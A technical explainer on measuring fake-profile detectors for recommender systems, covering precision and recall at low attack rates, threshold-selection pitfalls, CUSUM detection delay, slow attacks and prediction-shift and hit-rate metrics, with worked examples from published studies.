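Despite its area of 0.723, the baseline would flag only about three fakes in the running example, along with about 100 genuine users. The combined features would flag about 29 fakes and, again, about 100 genuine users. From the first row to the last, the area rises by about a fifth, while recall rises tenfold.

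The reported precision-recall area of 0.723 is possible only because fakes were much more common in the test data than they are in a 1% attack. At an attack size of 1%, a detector with the baseline's recall could not have an area above about 0.34, even if all the fakes it missed scored just below the threshold. Under the same assumption, an area of 0.723 requires an attack size of at least 6.7%. The actual attack size in the test data was probably much higher, since the missed fakes are unlikely to have all scored just below the threshold. If half of the test cases were fake, precision at the baseline's threshold would be 74%, which would fit the reported area well.

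At the same false alarm rate, the dynamic features catch over seven times as many fakes as the baseline, regardless of the share of fakes. Semenov and colleagues recommend the combined detector as an additional source of risk scores for auditing, filtering and monitoring, not as a defence on its own. The figures support this recommendation, because more than three quarters of the detector's flags would be wrong in a 1% attack.

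### AlignPoison at a 1% false alarm rate

In the experiments in *AlignPoison*, published in October 2026, Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP) caught few or none of the fakes, although the attack greatly increased how often its target items were recommended. Zhang, Tan and colleagues designed FAP in *Catch the Black Sheep* to detect fakes without knowing the attacker's strategy. It starts from a few suspicious users and spreads suspicion through the network that connects users and items.

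*AlignPoison* covers 12 combinations of dataset, poisoning ratio and network design. In each, the threshold was the score that 1% of clean users exceeded.

| Data | Recall of FAP at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| Office products | 0.0% to 0.5% |
| Short videos | 0.0% to 0.3% |

In ten of the 12 combinations, FAP caught less than the 1% of fakes expected from random flagging, and in the other two it caught only slightly more. These percentages are based on very few flagged fakes. The poisoning ratios imply roughly 200 to 400 injected histories per test, so one more detected fake raises recall by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. The results are consistent with a detector no better than chance, but the differences between datasets may be noise.

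A second test in *AlignPoison* did find traces of the fakes. It measured how far each user's history lay from typical clean histories, using the recommender's hidden states, the numbers that represent a history inside the model. The table compares the test's areas under the ROC curve for AlignPoison's fakes and for fakes from a bandwagon attack.

| Data | AlignPoison | Bandwagon |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.64 | 0.88 |
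| Office products | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Short videos | 0.71 | 0.94 |

So an AlignPoison fake looks more unusual than a random clean history about two times in three. These areas are not directly comparable with FAP's recall because they cover every threshold. But if the scores of fake and clean histories followed bell curves of equal width, areas of 0.64 to 0.71 would correspond to a recall of only about 3% to 6% at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with about 25% to 45% for the bandwagon fakes. The hidden states may therefore contain more evidence than FAP uses but still be of little help to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

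The bandwagon results also serve as a control, showing that the hidden-state test can detect some fakes on these data. Its weaker results on AlignPoison's fakes are therefore evidence about the attack. *AlignPoison* gives no such comparison for FAP, which might have failed on bandwagon fakes as well. Two other papers suggest this is possible. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes that FAP's approach needs some labelled users to start from, whereas *AlignPoison* chose five starting users by rules of thumb, such as how active they were and how rare their items were. In *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023), FAP had relatively high precision and recall against most attacks on the film dataset FilmTrust but struggled to find fakes on Yelp.

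### Thresholds chosen with knowledge of the attack

A researcher who has planted the fakes can try every threshold and report the one with the best F-measure. An operator cannot do this without labels. The reported figure is the best the detector could have achieved on that attack, and a threshold chosen in advance would usually do worse. Arp and colleagues call this mistake biased parameter selection and list it among ten pitfalls in security research. A review from August 2026, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, still recommends reading the list before designing an experiment.

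A less obvious form of the same mistake is to assume that the number of fakes is known. If a test contains 100 fakes, the researcher flags the 100 most suspicious profiles. Each genuine user flagged then means one fake missed, so false positives equal false negatives, and precision, recall and the F-measure are all the same. In the list of 14 profiles, flagging the top four makes all three 75%. Fourure and colleagues point out that readers can spot the practice this way, since if a paper reports identical figures for all three, the researchers probably used the true number of anomalies to set the threshold.

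Some detectors of fake profiles depend on values that must be set in advance. *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) criticises an early detector for needing to know the number of fake profiles beforehand. That detector uses principal component analysis to look for profiles that vary together. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) proposes a related detector that flags users who correlate strongly with many others. It has one threshold for the strength of the correlation and another for the number of users involved, and the paper acknowledges that accuracy depends on setting the second correctly.

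On the film site, a detector that always flags 100 profiles could be perfect when there are 100 fakes. But its precision cannot exceed 10% if the attacker adds only ten, and its recall cannot exceed 10% if the attacker adds 1,000. If there is no attack, it flags 100 genuine users.

Fourure and colleagues measured how much such choices can inflate results, using general anomaly-detection datasets instead of recommender data. They kept the same type of model and changed only the test procedure, one step at a time. The table shows the results for two datasets, one of heart-rhythm records and one of network connections.

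| Test procedure | F-measure, heart rhythm | ROC area, heart rhythm | F-measure, network | ROC area, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the training data | 0.451 | 0.809 | 0.102 | 0.736 |
| Training anomalies moved to the test set, threshold from the true share of anomalies there | 0.715 | 0.806 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Same, with fewer normal records in the test set | 0.867 | 0.803 | 0.940 | 0.735 |
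| Same, with the threshold that gives the best F-measure | 0.888 | 0.799 | 0.971 | 0.737 |

On the network data, the F-measure rose from 0.102 to 0.971 although the ROC area hardly changed. Choosing the best threshold in the last step added only 0.02 to 0.03. Most of the increase came earlier, when anomalies became more common in the test set and the threshold began to depend on their true share. Both changes occur in the second row, so the table does not separate their effects.

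*AlignPoison*'s procedure avoids this problem because its threshold depends only on the scores of clean users. An operator has no certified clean users but can approximate the procedure by setting a threshold that flags the top 1% of all profiles at a time when an attack seems unlikely. The false alarm rate should then stay near 1% under any attack, as long as genuine users behave as before. Recall will still vary between attacks, so researchers need to report it separately for each one, preferably including attacks that were not used to set the threshold.

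Setting a threshold to meet a fixed false alarm rate requires many genuine users. In Swarup and colleagues' audit of fraud detectors, the test set had 571 profiles, of which 544 were genuine. A 1% false alarm rate would allow only five false flags, so the threshold would depend on the scores of a few genuine users.

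## Detection delay

A site that accepts new users around the clock needs a detector that runs continuously. Detection delay measures how soon after the start of an attack that detector raises the alarm. If the first attack profile is the 5,001st to join the site and the detector raises the alarm at the 5,008th, the delay is eight profiles, counting the first and last. The average detection delay is the mean over many staged attacks.

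To measure detection delay, a study must define when the attack starts and when the alarm occurs. An attacker may open accounts weeks before using them, so the attack could start with the first new account, the first filler rating or the first rating of the target item. The alarm could occur when a score crosses the threshold or when a reviewer confirms the attack. A study that counts from the first rating of the target to the crossing of the threshold will report a shorter delay than one that counts from the first account to the reviewer's decision, even for the same sequence of events.

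### False alarms per profile and per day

A detector that raises an alarm at every profile has no delay, so a delay figure means little unless it comes with the frequency of false alarms. That frequency depends on the number of new profiles as well as the false alarm rate. If 1,000 new profiles arrive each day and a detector wrongly flags 5% of them, it raises 50 false alarms a day, or about one every 29 minutes. On a site with 20 new profiles a day, the same detector raises one false alarm a day.

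The usual measure for continuous detectors is the average run length, the mean time between false alarms when there is no attack. If every flag counts as an alarm, a 5% false alarm rate gives an average run length of 20 profiles.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies these measures to raising an alarm when a language model starts to make things up in the middle of a text. The texts average about 120 tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Limiting false alarms to one text in 100 requires a rate of about one in 10,000 per token, because every token is another chance for a false alarm. A recommender site has the same problem when it converts a false alarm rate per profile into a rate per day.

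### CUSUM step by step

The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, is the standard procedure for detecting a change quickly with few false alarms. It adds up evidence from successive observations, so several mildly suspicious profiles close together can raise an alarm that none would raise alone.

For each new profile, the procedure first calculates a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better an attack explains the observation than normal traffic does:

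step = ln (probability of the observation during an attack ÷ its probability without one)

It then adds the step to a running sum S, which it resets to zero whenever the sum would become negative:

new S = max(0, old S + step)

The detector raises an alarm when the sum S reaches a threshold h. Without the reset, months of normal traffic would push S far below zero, and an attack would have to raise it all the way back up before it could trigger an alarm.

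Suppose a simple program marks 95% of fake profiles and 5% of genuine ones as suspicious. Before the attack, a new profile looks suspicious with probability 0.05. During the attack, half of the new profiles are fake, which raises the probability to 0.5. A suspicious profile adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.05) = 2.30 to the sum, and an unsuspicious one changes it by ln(0.5 ÷ 0.95) = −0.64. The threshold in this example is 6.9.

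| New profile | Attack under way? | Looks suspicious? | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | +2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | no | no | −0.64 | 1.66 |
| 3 | no | no | −0.64 | 1.02 |
| 4 | no | no | −0.64 | 0.38 |
| 5 | no | no | −0.64 | 0 (reset) |
| 6 | yes | yes | +2.30 | 2.30 |
| 7 | yes | no | −0.64 | 1.66 |
| 8 | yes | yes | +2.30 | 3.96 |
| 9 | yes | no | −0.64 | 3.32 |
| 10 | yes | yes | +2.30 | 5.62 |
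| 11 | yes | yes | +2.30 | 7.92 (alarm) |

The attack starts with profile 6 and the alarm comes at profile 11, a delay of six profiles. The operator can also estimate when the attack began, because the sum was last at zero just before profile 6.

The theoretical lower bound on the average run length is e^h, or about 1,000 profiles for h = 6.9. The exact average is about 4,800 profiles. During the attack, the sum rises by an average of 0.5 × 2.30 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.83 per profile, so it needs roughly 6.9 ÷ 0.83 = 8.3 profiles to reach the threshold. An exact calculation gives an average delay of 8.4 profiles.

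| Threshold h | Guaranteed run length | Exact run length | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10 profiles | 20 profiles | 2.0 profiles |
| 4.6 | 100 profiles | 370 profiles | 5.3 profiles |
| 6.9 | 1,000 profiles | 4,800 profiles | 8.4 profiles |

At the lowest threshold, the detector raises an alarm at every suspicious profile. With 1,000 new profiles a day, switching to the highest threshold reduces false alarms from 50 a day to about one every five days and delays detection by only six more profiles.

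Even so, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% over a day and more than 99% over a month. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) notes that the probability of a false alarm may not be a practical measure when nobody knows how long a system will run, and uses the average run length instead.

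### How short the delay can be

The average step during an attack, 0.83 in the example, is known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how different the observations are with and without an attack. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that, for long run lengths, the worst-case average delay of any detector is at least about

ln (average run length) ÷ divergence

An operator can therefore shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms or by collecting better evidence from each profile. Halving the delay by accepting more false alarms would mean cutting a run length of 1,000 profiles to about 32. Doubling the divergence would halve the delay with no extra false alarms. Naha and colleagues take the second approach for industrial control systems. Their system adds a secret random signal to its own control inputs, which makes forged sensor readings easier to distinguish from real ones.

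Itkin's experiments also suggest that improving the evidence shortens delay more than improving how a detector adds it up. At an average run length of 100 tokens, the delay among detected cases fell from 30.8 tokens for a simple linear score to 11.5 for a neural network with CUSUM. A better score for each token accounted for 12.9 tokens of the reduction, and CUSUM for 4.5. When Itkin ran CUSUM with a poor statistical model of the data, the delay was about 41 tokens, longer than with the linear score alone. An operator who guesses the two probabilities badly could also get a longer delay with CUSUM than with a simpler method.

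The calculated run length also assumes that profiles arrive independently. On a real site, a television broadcast might bring hundreds of genuine fans of one film on the same evening, and their similar profiles could raise a false alarm. Researchers should therefore measure the run length on real traffic from a period without attacks. This takes a lot of data, because with an average run length of 4,800 profiles, the 943 users of the smallest MovieLens dataset would produce only about 0.2 false alarms, and the 6,040 users of the next one about 1.3.

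### Worst-case delay

The delay also depends on the value of the sum when the attack starts. In the example, the delay averages 8.4 profiles if the sum is zero, but 6.4 if the last genuine user looked suspicious and left the sum at 2.30.

Lorden's criterion averages the delay over what happens after the attack starts, but it assumes the worst starting time and the preceding genuine profiles that leave the detector least prepared. Moshe Pollak's milder criterion, from 1985, also assumes the worst starting time, but it averages over the preceding genuine profiles too, considering only cases with no false alarm before the attack. For the CUSUM in the example, both criteria give 8.4 profiles, because the sum is always zero when an attack begins with the first profile, and detection takes longest from zero.

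A third approach treats the starting time as random. Gupta, Sikdar and Chattopadhyay (2020), in *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack*, compare random and worst-case starting times for attacks on sensors that send readings to a remote computer. For random starts, they minimise the mean delay for a given probability of false alarm, and the best rule raises the alarm once the estimated probability of an attack is high enough. They use a version of CUSUM when the attacker chooses the most damaging time to start. This second case is closer to recommender poisoning, since an attacker can time the fake profiles for a product launch or a holiday sale.

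### Sequential detection of fake profiles

Aktukmak, Yilmaz and Uysal applied these ideas to recommenders in *Sequential Attack Detection in Recommender Systems* (2021). Their detector examines new profiles in order of creation. A statistical model first combines each user's ratings with attributes such as age and gender into a compact description. The detector then reduces this description to a single number and feeds that number into a procedure similar to CUSUM.

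The paper reports that the method outperformed existing ones on three real datasets, both at identifying fake profiles and at sequential detection. It describes the method as quick to detect persistent attacks, as one would expect when evidence accumulates. If there were only a few isolated fakes, the sum would have time to return to zero.

*Multimodal Data Fusion and Attack Detection in Recommender Systems*, Aktukmak's dissertation, which includes this work, compares the detector with baselines that use only rating patterns, so some of the detector's advantage may come from the additional user data. To separate the effect of the data from that of the detection method, a researcher could give the baselines the same attributes, or run the CUSUM step on their scores, as Itkin did for language models. The attributes might also be less useful on a real site, where attackers can choose whatever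 age and gender best fit their fake ratings.

### Time-window detectors

Most recommender research that uses timing looks for unusual windows in an item's rating history and does not measure detection delay. These experiments date from 2006 to 2019 and use simple attacks, so their detection rates are mainly of historical interest. Two detectors from 2026, TH-GNN and the phase-dynamic model, also use the timing of activity, but as evidence about individual users.

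In *Attack detection in time series for recommender systems*, Zhang, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2006) grouped each item's ratings into windows of k consecutive ratings and calculated the average and entropy of each window. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the possible scores. A burst of top ratings raises the average and usually lowers the entropy. They derived the best window size for an attack with a known number of fake ratings, and a method of adjusting the size when the number is unknown. If the detector evaluates only full windows, the window size also affects the detection delay. With windows of 50 ratings, the detector cannot raise an alarm about an attack that begins at the first rating of a window until the 50th.

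Williams's 2006 report says that detection should come "as quickly as possible", before recommendations get much worse, but it reports only precision and recall for the control charts and the three-day windows. The control-chart tests ignore when the ratings arrived, so their results have no start time from which to measure a delay. The window method works in time order, treating the first 20 windows as clean history and then checking each new one. If it flags two of the 20 windows in an attack, recall is the same whether they are the first two or the last two, but the delay is three days if they are the first two and 57 days if they are the last two.

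The window method had much lower precision than the control charts, which may be partly due to its formula. It flags a window whose average rating differs from the historical average by more than 1.96 × σ ÷ √n, where σ is the standard deviation of past ratings and n is their number. The average of a window with few new ratings varies far more than these limits allow. For a film with 25 past ratings, an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the limits are 3.11 and 3.89. If only one person rates the film in the next three days, the method flags the window whatever whole-number rating that person gives.

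*Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2015) splits an item's rating history into windows at long gaps between ratings, so that a burst of ratings stays together. A chi-squared test then checks whether the ratings in each window are distributed differently from the others. For films with at least 20 ratings, the method detected over 90% of attacks at attack sizes of 3% or more and wrongly flagged about 6% of normal windows.

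Gao and colleagues do not report detection delay, and their method does not directly measure it. The method begins with the first and last ratings in an item's history and scales every gap by the longest and shortest ones, so it needs the whole history in advance. A new rating could change where it divides the earlier data. To measure delay, a researcher would have to rerun the method after every rating and record when it first flagged the attack. The researcher would also have to convert the false alarm rate from a share of windows to a number of alarms per day. If each of the 1,682 films in the dataset had ten normal windows, a 6% rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms over the seven months of data, or nearly five a day.

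Two later variants also leave out delay. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm*, divided 215 days of MovieLens ratings into four-day blocks. A Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the next value and corrects itself after seeing it, estimates the total of an item's ratings after each block. The method signals a possible attack if both the total error and the average error per rating are too high, then flags users who gave the item the highest rating in that block. Liu and colleagues report precision and recall, but they could easily have recorded delay too, because the filter processes the blocks in order. If it checks only completed blocks, the alarm can come up to four days after the attack starts, even when the first block is enough to detect it.

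*Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) presents the other variant. It also divides the history at long gaps but compares the windows with a t-test, chosen because it works with few ratings. In the paper's experiments, the detection rate for push attacks with ten fakes was 96.5%, compared with 75% for the method of Gao and colleagues. For nuke attacks, the method of Zhang, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a detection rate based on average ratings that fell from 98% with ten fakes to 59% with 50. Yuan and colleagues attribute this drop to fixed windows, which split a large attack into several parts.

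However, they define the detection rate as the share of fake profiles that the method finds. A method that flags the first part of an attack and misses the rest gets a low score, even though it would have given the operator an early warning. Gao and colleagues instead count an attack as detected if the method flags an abnormal window. So the two papers' detection rates are not comparable, and neither shows which method would raise an alarm first.

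### Choosing a unit

A delay of 8.4 profiles lasts about 12 minutes on a site with 1,000 new profiles a day, but about 20 hours on a site with ten. Measuring delay in profiles is better for comparing detectors because it does not depend on how busy the site is, while measuring it in hours is more useful for planning how often staff should check the alarms. Ratings are the natural unit for a detector that monitors one item, although 20 ratings may take a minute to arrive for a new blockbuster and a year for an obscure documentary.

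The run length must be in the same unit as the delay, and the operator has to add up the false alarms from all the monitors. Suppose a site runs a separate CUSUM for each film, with an average run length of 1,000 ratings. The smallest MovieLens dataset has 100,000 ratings collected over seven months, so together the monitors would raise about 100 false alarms, or one every two days.

### Missed attacks and early alarms

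If a detector never raises an alarm, its delay is undefined. The easiest solution is to average only over the attacks it catches, but this can improve a detector's average delay when it misses the difficult ones. Itkin reports recall next to delay, so readers can see when a short delay comes with missed attacks. All three detectors in the table have an average run length of 100 tokens.

| Detector in Itkin's experiment | Delay when it catches the onset | Share of onsets caught |
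|---|---|---|
| Linear score, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The fastest detector catches the fewest cases, so Itkin also averages the delay over all cases. Each miss counts as the longest possible delay, which is the number of tokens left in the text. This raises the averages to between 56 and 66 tokens.

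Including missed attacks in the average delay can reverse a ranking of poisoning detectors. Suppose a researcher stages ten attacks of 100 profiles each. Detector A catches three of them after an average of 12 profiles, and detector B catches eight after an average of 30. If each miss counts as 100 profiles, A averages 73.6 and B averages 44. These averages depend on the length of the attack, so the researcher should state it. Alternatively, the researcher can report the share of attacks caught within, say, 20, 50 and 100 profiles, which avoids assigning a delay to misses.

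An alarm can also go off before the attack starts. Itkin's definition counts this false alarm as a delay of zero. In the CUSUM example, if the attack begins 2,400 profiles after monitoring starts, about 39% of test runs will already have had a false alarm. Counting these runs as zero delay would lower the average from 8.4 profiles to about 5.1. Researchers can instead leave these runs out, as Pollak's criterion does, or restart the detector after each false alarm.

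### Slow attacks

Attackers can delay the alarm by adding their profiles slowly. The next table uses the same CUSUM, still set up for an attack in which half of new profiles are fake.

| Share of new profiles that are fake | Share that look suspicious | Average profiles until an alarm | Fakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4,800 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.9% | 2,700 | 27 |
| 1 in 10 | 14% | 150 | 15 |
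| 1 in 2 | 50% | 8.4 | 4 |

When one new profile in ten is fake, the delay is about 18 times as long as in the fast attack, but the attacker has added fewer than four times as many fakes by the time of the alarm. A study of slow attacks should report both the delay and the number of fakes added. Adjusting the steps to suit the slower attack would hardly help, because each profile provides only about a fourteenth as much evidence as in the fast attack. By Lorden's formula, a detector with the same run length would still need about 145 profiles.

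If one new profile in 100 were fake and 1,000 new profiles arrived each day, the 100 fakes in the running example would take ten days to appear. An alarm would come after about 2,700 profiles on average, but false alarms come every 4,800 profiles, so the operator would have little reason to think the alarm was real.

Williams noted that time-based detection forces attackers to spread their profiles over a longer period. This offers some protection in itself, because the fake profiles take longer to accumulate.

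### Invented timestamps

In a staged attack, the researcher decides when each fake rating arrives, and this decision can determine the result. Yuan and colleagues left at most 1,000 seconds between successive fakes, so even their largest attack, with 50 fakes, lasted less than 14 hours.

Their method stops dividing a window when the difference between its longest and shortest gaps is below a limit, which they chose by testing different values on staged attacks. For three of the four kinds of film, the range of best values began at 0.278 hours (1,000 seconds). If all the gaps between fakes are shorter than 1,000 seconds, any limit above that value keeps the attack in one window, so the best values partly reflect the timing that the researchers gave the staged attacks. The same limit could divide the fakes among many windows if an attacker left irregular gaps of several hours.

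Gao and colleagues also assume a short burst, because attackers want to save costs. This is plausible for an attacker who pays for labour by the hour, but one who uses a script can spread the attack out at no extra cost. Williams uses random attack times over 60 days, which is a harder test.

Genuine timestamps can also mislead. According to Gao and colleagues, new MovieLens users must rate 15 films when they join, so many ratings arrive in bursts unrelated to when people watched the films. A detector that looks for bursts may have a different run length on a shopping site, where people usually review one purchase at a time. Researchers who report delay should therefore repeat the test with several attack schedules and publish how they generated the timestamps.

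### When delay matters

Detection delay matters most when new data affects recommendations immediately. A neighbour-based recommender can use a fake profile as soon as the attacker has entered its ratings, so users may see distorted recommendations for as long as the attack goes undetected.

Models such as LightGCN learn from a batch of data and don't change until the operator retrains them. If retraining happens at midnight and an attack starts at noon, an alarm after 12 minutes and one after six hours are equally good, provided the operator removes the fake profiles before midnight. In that case, the share of attacks stopped before the next retraining is a more useful metric than delay. If attacks start at random times of day, a six-hour delay lets 25% of them reach the model, compared with about 1% for a 12-minute delay. With weekly retraining, the figures are 3.6% and 0.1%, so the operator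 might prefer a slower detector that makes fewer mistakes. An attacker who knows the schedule can add fake profiles just before the deadline, which would defeat both detectors unless the operator holds back the newest data until the next cycle.

Detection delay has little meaning in a one-off audit. A company that searches five years of ratings for old attacks already has all the data, and the order in which it examines the profiles makes no difference to the recommendations. The methods of Gao and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues suit this task, and precision and recall are appropriate measures of their performance.

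## Prediction shift and hit-rate change

Prediction shift and the change in the target item's hit rate measure an attack's harm by comparing the recommender's output with and without the fake data. This harm can't be inferred from how many fake profiles a detector catches or how quickly it catches them. A detector can catch most of them within minutes and still leave the target item at the top of many recommendation lists, or miss every one in an attack that had no effect.

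### From one prediction to an average

Let p be the rating that the recommender predicts for one user and one item using clean data, and p′ the rating it predicts after the attack. For that pair,

prediction shift = p′ − p

Under the weighted formula, Alice's predicted rating of Eve's book rose from 2.47 to 3.67, a shift of 1.2. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues average such shifts over users for each target item, then average the results over the target items to get one figure for the attack. Their 2005 experiments used 50 target films and generally 50 test users, so a single reported shift could summarise 2,500 predictions.

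The average depends on which users the researcher includes. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) averages only over users who have not rated the target, because the others don't need a prediction. On the film site in the running example, 300 of the 10,000 genuine users have rated the target, so this average would cover the other 9,700. The choice makes little difference here, but it could matter for a blockbuster that most users have already rated.

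New items cause a different problem, because a purely collaborative recommender has no basis for predicting the rating of a film that nobody has rated. In that case p does not exist unless the program has a default. The system Williams tested defaults to the user's average rating when no suitable neighbour has rated the film. For a new film, the shift therefore measures the distance from a default rather than from an earlier estimate of how much the user would like it.

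Papers also use different sign conventions. With p′ − p, a successful push attack gives a positive shift and a successful nuke attack gives a negative one. Lam and Riedl count a shift as positive whenever the prediction moves in the direction the attacker wants. A shift of −0.5 for a nuke attack therefore means that the prediction fell, as the attacker intended, under the first convention, but that it rose under the second.

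### Stability and two kinds of "power of attack"

Prediction shift comes from O'Mahony and colleagues in the early 2000s. They distinguished robustness, which compares the whole system's performance before and after an attack, from stability, which concerns the predictions for the attacked items. Later, Williams described stability as the shift in the attacked item's ratings, while Lam and Riedl described it as the proportion of target predictions that the attack does not move beyond a chosen threshold.

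O'Mahony and colleagues also used "power of attack" for two different quantities. In a 2002 paper, it meant the share of target predictions that the attack failed to move all the way to the highest or lowest rating. In a later article, it meant the average change towards that rating. Lam and Riedl kept the name for the first quantity and called the second "prediction shift".

Suppose an attacker pushes a film and the predictions for five users change as follows.

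| User | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| E | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The prediction shift is 0.62. Stability is 60% with a threshold of half a point, because the predictions for B, C and E moved by less than that. The power of attack is 80% under the 2002 definition, because only D's prediction reached 5, and 0.62 under the later definition. A high value means a weak attack under the 2002 definition but a strong one under the later one, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

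### Hit rate and top-N occupancy

Most sites show users a list of recommendations. The target's hit rate is the share of users who have it among their top N items. If the film site shows only films with a predicted rating of at least 4.5, users C and D in the table see the target after the attack but not before, so the hit rate rises from 0% to 40%.

"Hit rate" has another meaning in recommender research. Zhang and colleagues define HR@k as the share of test items (items that users actually chose) that appear in the top k recommendations. A higher HR@k in this sense means better recommendations, whereas a higher hit rate for a pushed target means a more successful attack. The phrase "changed HR@10 by two points" could therefore refer to either measure.

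Lam and Riedl proposed a related measure, expected top-N occupancy, which is the average number of target items in a user's list. When items tie, each target counts as its probability of appearing if ties are broken at random. In their example, the system shows five items and there are two targets. One target has the second-highest prediction, so it is certain to appear and counts as 1. The other ties with two ordinary items for the last two places, so it has a two-in-three chance of appearing and counts as 0.67. The expected occupancy is therefore 1.67. Without this rule, the result would depend on how the software happened to sort tied items. For a single target with no ties, occupancy and hit rate are the same.

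Researchers also have to choose N. Lam and Riedl chose 40 after examining 137,991 recommendation searches on MovieLens, where the median search ended within the first 40 films. Recent papers usually also report several shorter lists. Hit rate counts a hit at rank 1 the same as a hit at rank 40, although far more users will see the item at rank 1.

The change in hit rate can be reported as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the target appears in the lists of 50 of the film site's 10,000 users before an attack and 850 afterwards. Its hit rate rose from 0.5% to 8.5%, an increase of 8 percentage points or 1,600%. *AlignPoison* reports the difference in percentage points. It gives the same user histories to a clean model and a poisoned one and scores each history +1 if only the poisoned model recommends the target, −1 if only the clean model does, and 0 otherwise. The average score, multiplied by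 100, is the signed hit-rate difference. A result of 36.7 points could mean that 367 of 1,000 histories gained the target and none lost it, or that 400 gained it and 33 lost it.

A longer list can produce a smaller difference. If the clean model ranks the target 40th and the poisoned model ranks it second, the history counts as +1 for a list of ten but 0 for a list of 50, because both models include the target in the longer list. Comparing several list lengths therefore helps distinguish an attack that introduces an item from one that moves it up.

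### Predictions above and below the cut-off

In the next table, the film site again recommends a film only if its predicted rating is at least 4.5. Each row covers 1,000 users whose predictions all move by the same amount.

| Before | After | Prediction shift | New hits | Shift as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 33% |
| 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 33% |
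| 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 80% |

The first attack has five times the prediction shift of the second but doesn't put the film on any user's list. If the site only shows lists, the second attack does all the harm. If users look films up and read the predicted rating, the first may do more harm, because it raises that rating from clearly poor to middling.

The third row shows that hit rate can miss an attack that is close to succeeding. The attack has raised the predictions almost to the cut-off, and another tenth of a point would put the film on 1,000 lists. A nuke attack can succeed with only a small downward shift. Moving 1,000 predictions from 4.6 to 4.4 removes the film from 1,000 lists, even though users' predicted ratings are still high.

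The last column shows relative shift, a measure from *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) that divides the prediction shift by the distance between the original prediction and the maximum rating of 5. The paper argues that prediction shift shows whether an attack raised the rating but not how powerful it was, since an item already predicted at 4.4 cannot rise by more than 0.6. It studies a recommender that gives everyone in a cluster of similar users the same list, so the hit rate within a cluster can only be 0% or 100%. Relative shift can take values in between, but it is the same for the first two attacks in the table, so it doesn't solve the cut-off problem.

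On a real site, the cut-off is the score of the last item on the list, which differs between users and can change during an attack. Mobasher and colleagues point out that fake profiles may also affect the scores of other items. If the target's score rises by half a point and its competitors' scores do too, its rank may not change.

### Lam and Riedl's 24 experiments

Lam and Riedl tested whether the two kinds of metric disagree. They used 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. Their 24 experiments covered every combination of two recommenders, two types of fake profile, push and nuke attacks, and 25, 50 or 100 fakes, which is at most 1.3% of users.

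The 22 target films had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and their average ratings ranged from 1.72 to 4.49. In each experiment, every fake profile gave all 22 targets the highest or lowest rating.

One recommender was user-based, like the one in Alice's bookshop. The other was item-based, meaning it finds films whose rating patterns resemble the target's and predicts Alice's opinion from her own ratings of those films. An attacker can influence which films count as similar but can't change Alice's ratings.

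The table shows the results for 100 fake profiles. "Random" and "average" refer to the type of attack. A positive shift is in the direction the attacker wanted. The final column is the starting occupancy (0.57 for the user-based recommender and 0.24 for the item-based one) multiplied by the reported change.

| Recommender | Attack | Fake profiles | Prediction shift | Change in top-40 occupancy | Target films per list afterwards |
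|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | push | random | 0.830 | +1,649% | 10.0 |
| User-based | push | average | 1.300 | +1,918% | 11.5 |
| User-based | nuke | random | 0.759 | −32% | 0.39 |
| User-based | nuke | average | 0.956 | −75% | 0.14 |
| Item-based | push | random | 0.069 | +229% | 0.79 |
| Item-based | push | average | 0.471 | +117% | 0.52 |
| Item-based | nuke | random | −0.092 | +333% | 1.04 |
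| Item-based | nuke | average | 0.361 | −71% | 0.07 |

In push attacks on the item-based recommender, average profiles caused almost seven times the prediction shift of random profiles, but random profiles caused about twice the increase in occupancy. An operator that displays star ratings would therefore worry more about average profiles, while one that displays a top-40 list would worry more about random profiles.

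The percentages make both effects look larger than they were. An occupancy of 0.24 means about one target film in every four lists, close to the 0.26 expected among 40 films chosen at random from the catalogue. A 229% increase added only about half a target film per list. The average target's hit rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, from about 1.1% of lists to 3.6%. The strongest attack on the user-based recommender raised the average hit rate by about 50 points, from 2.6% to 52%, and filled more than a quarter of the list with target films.

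The two metrics can also move in opposite directions when an attacker adds more fake profiles. When Lam and Riedl increased the number of average profiles pushing films on the item-based recommender from 25 to 100, the prediction shift rose from 0.363 to 0.471, but the increase in occupancy fell from 158% to 117%. Perhaps the larger attack also raised the predictions for other films, which then competed for the same 40 places.

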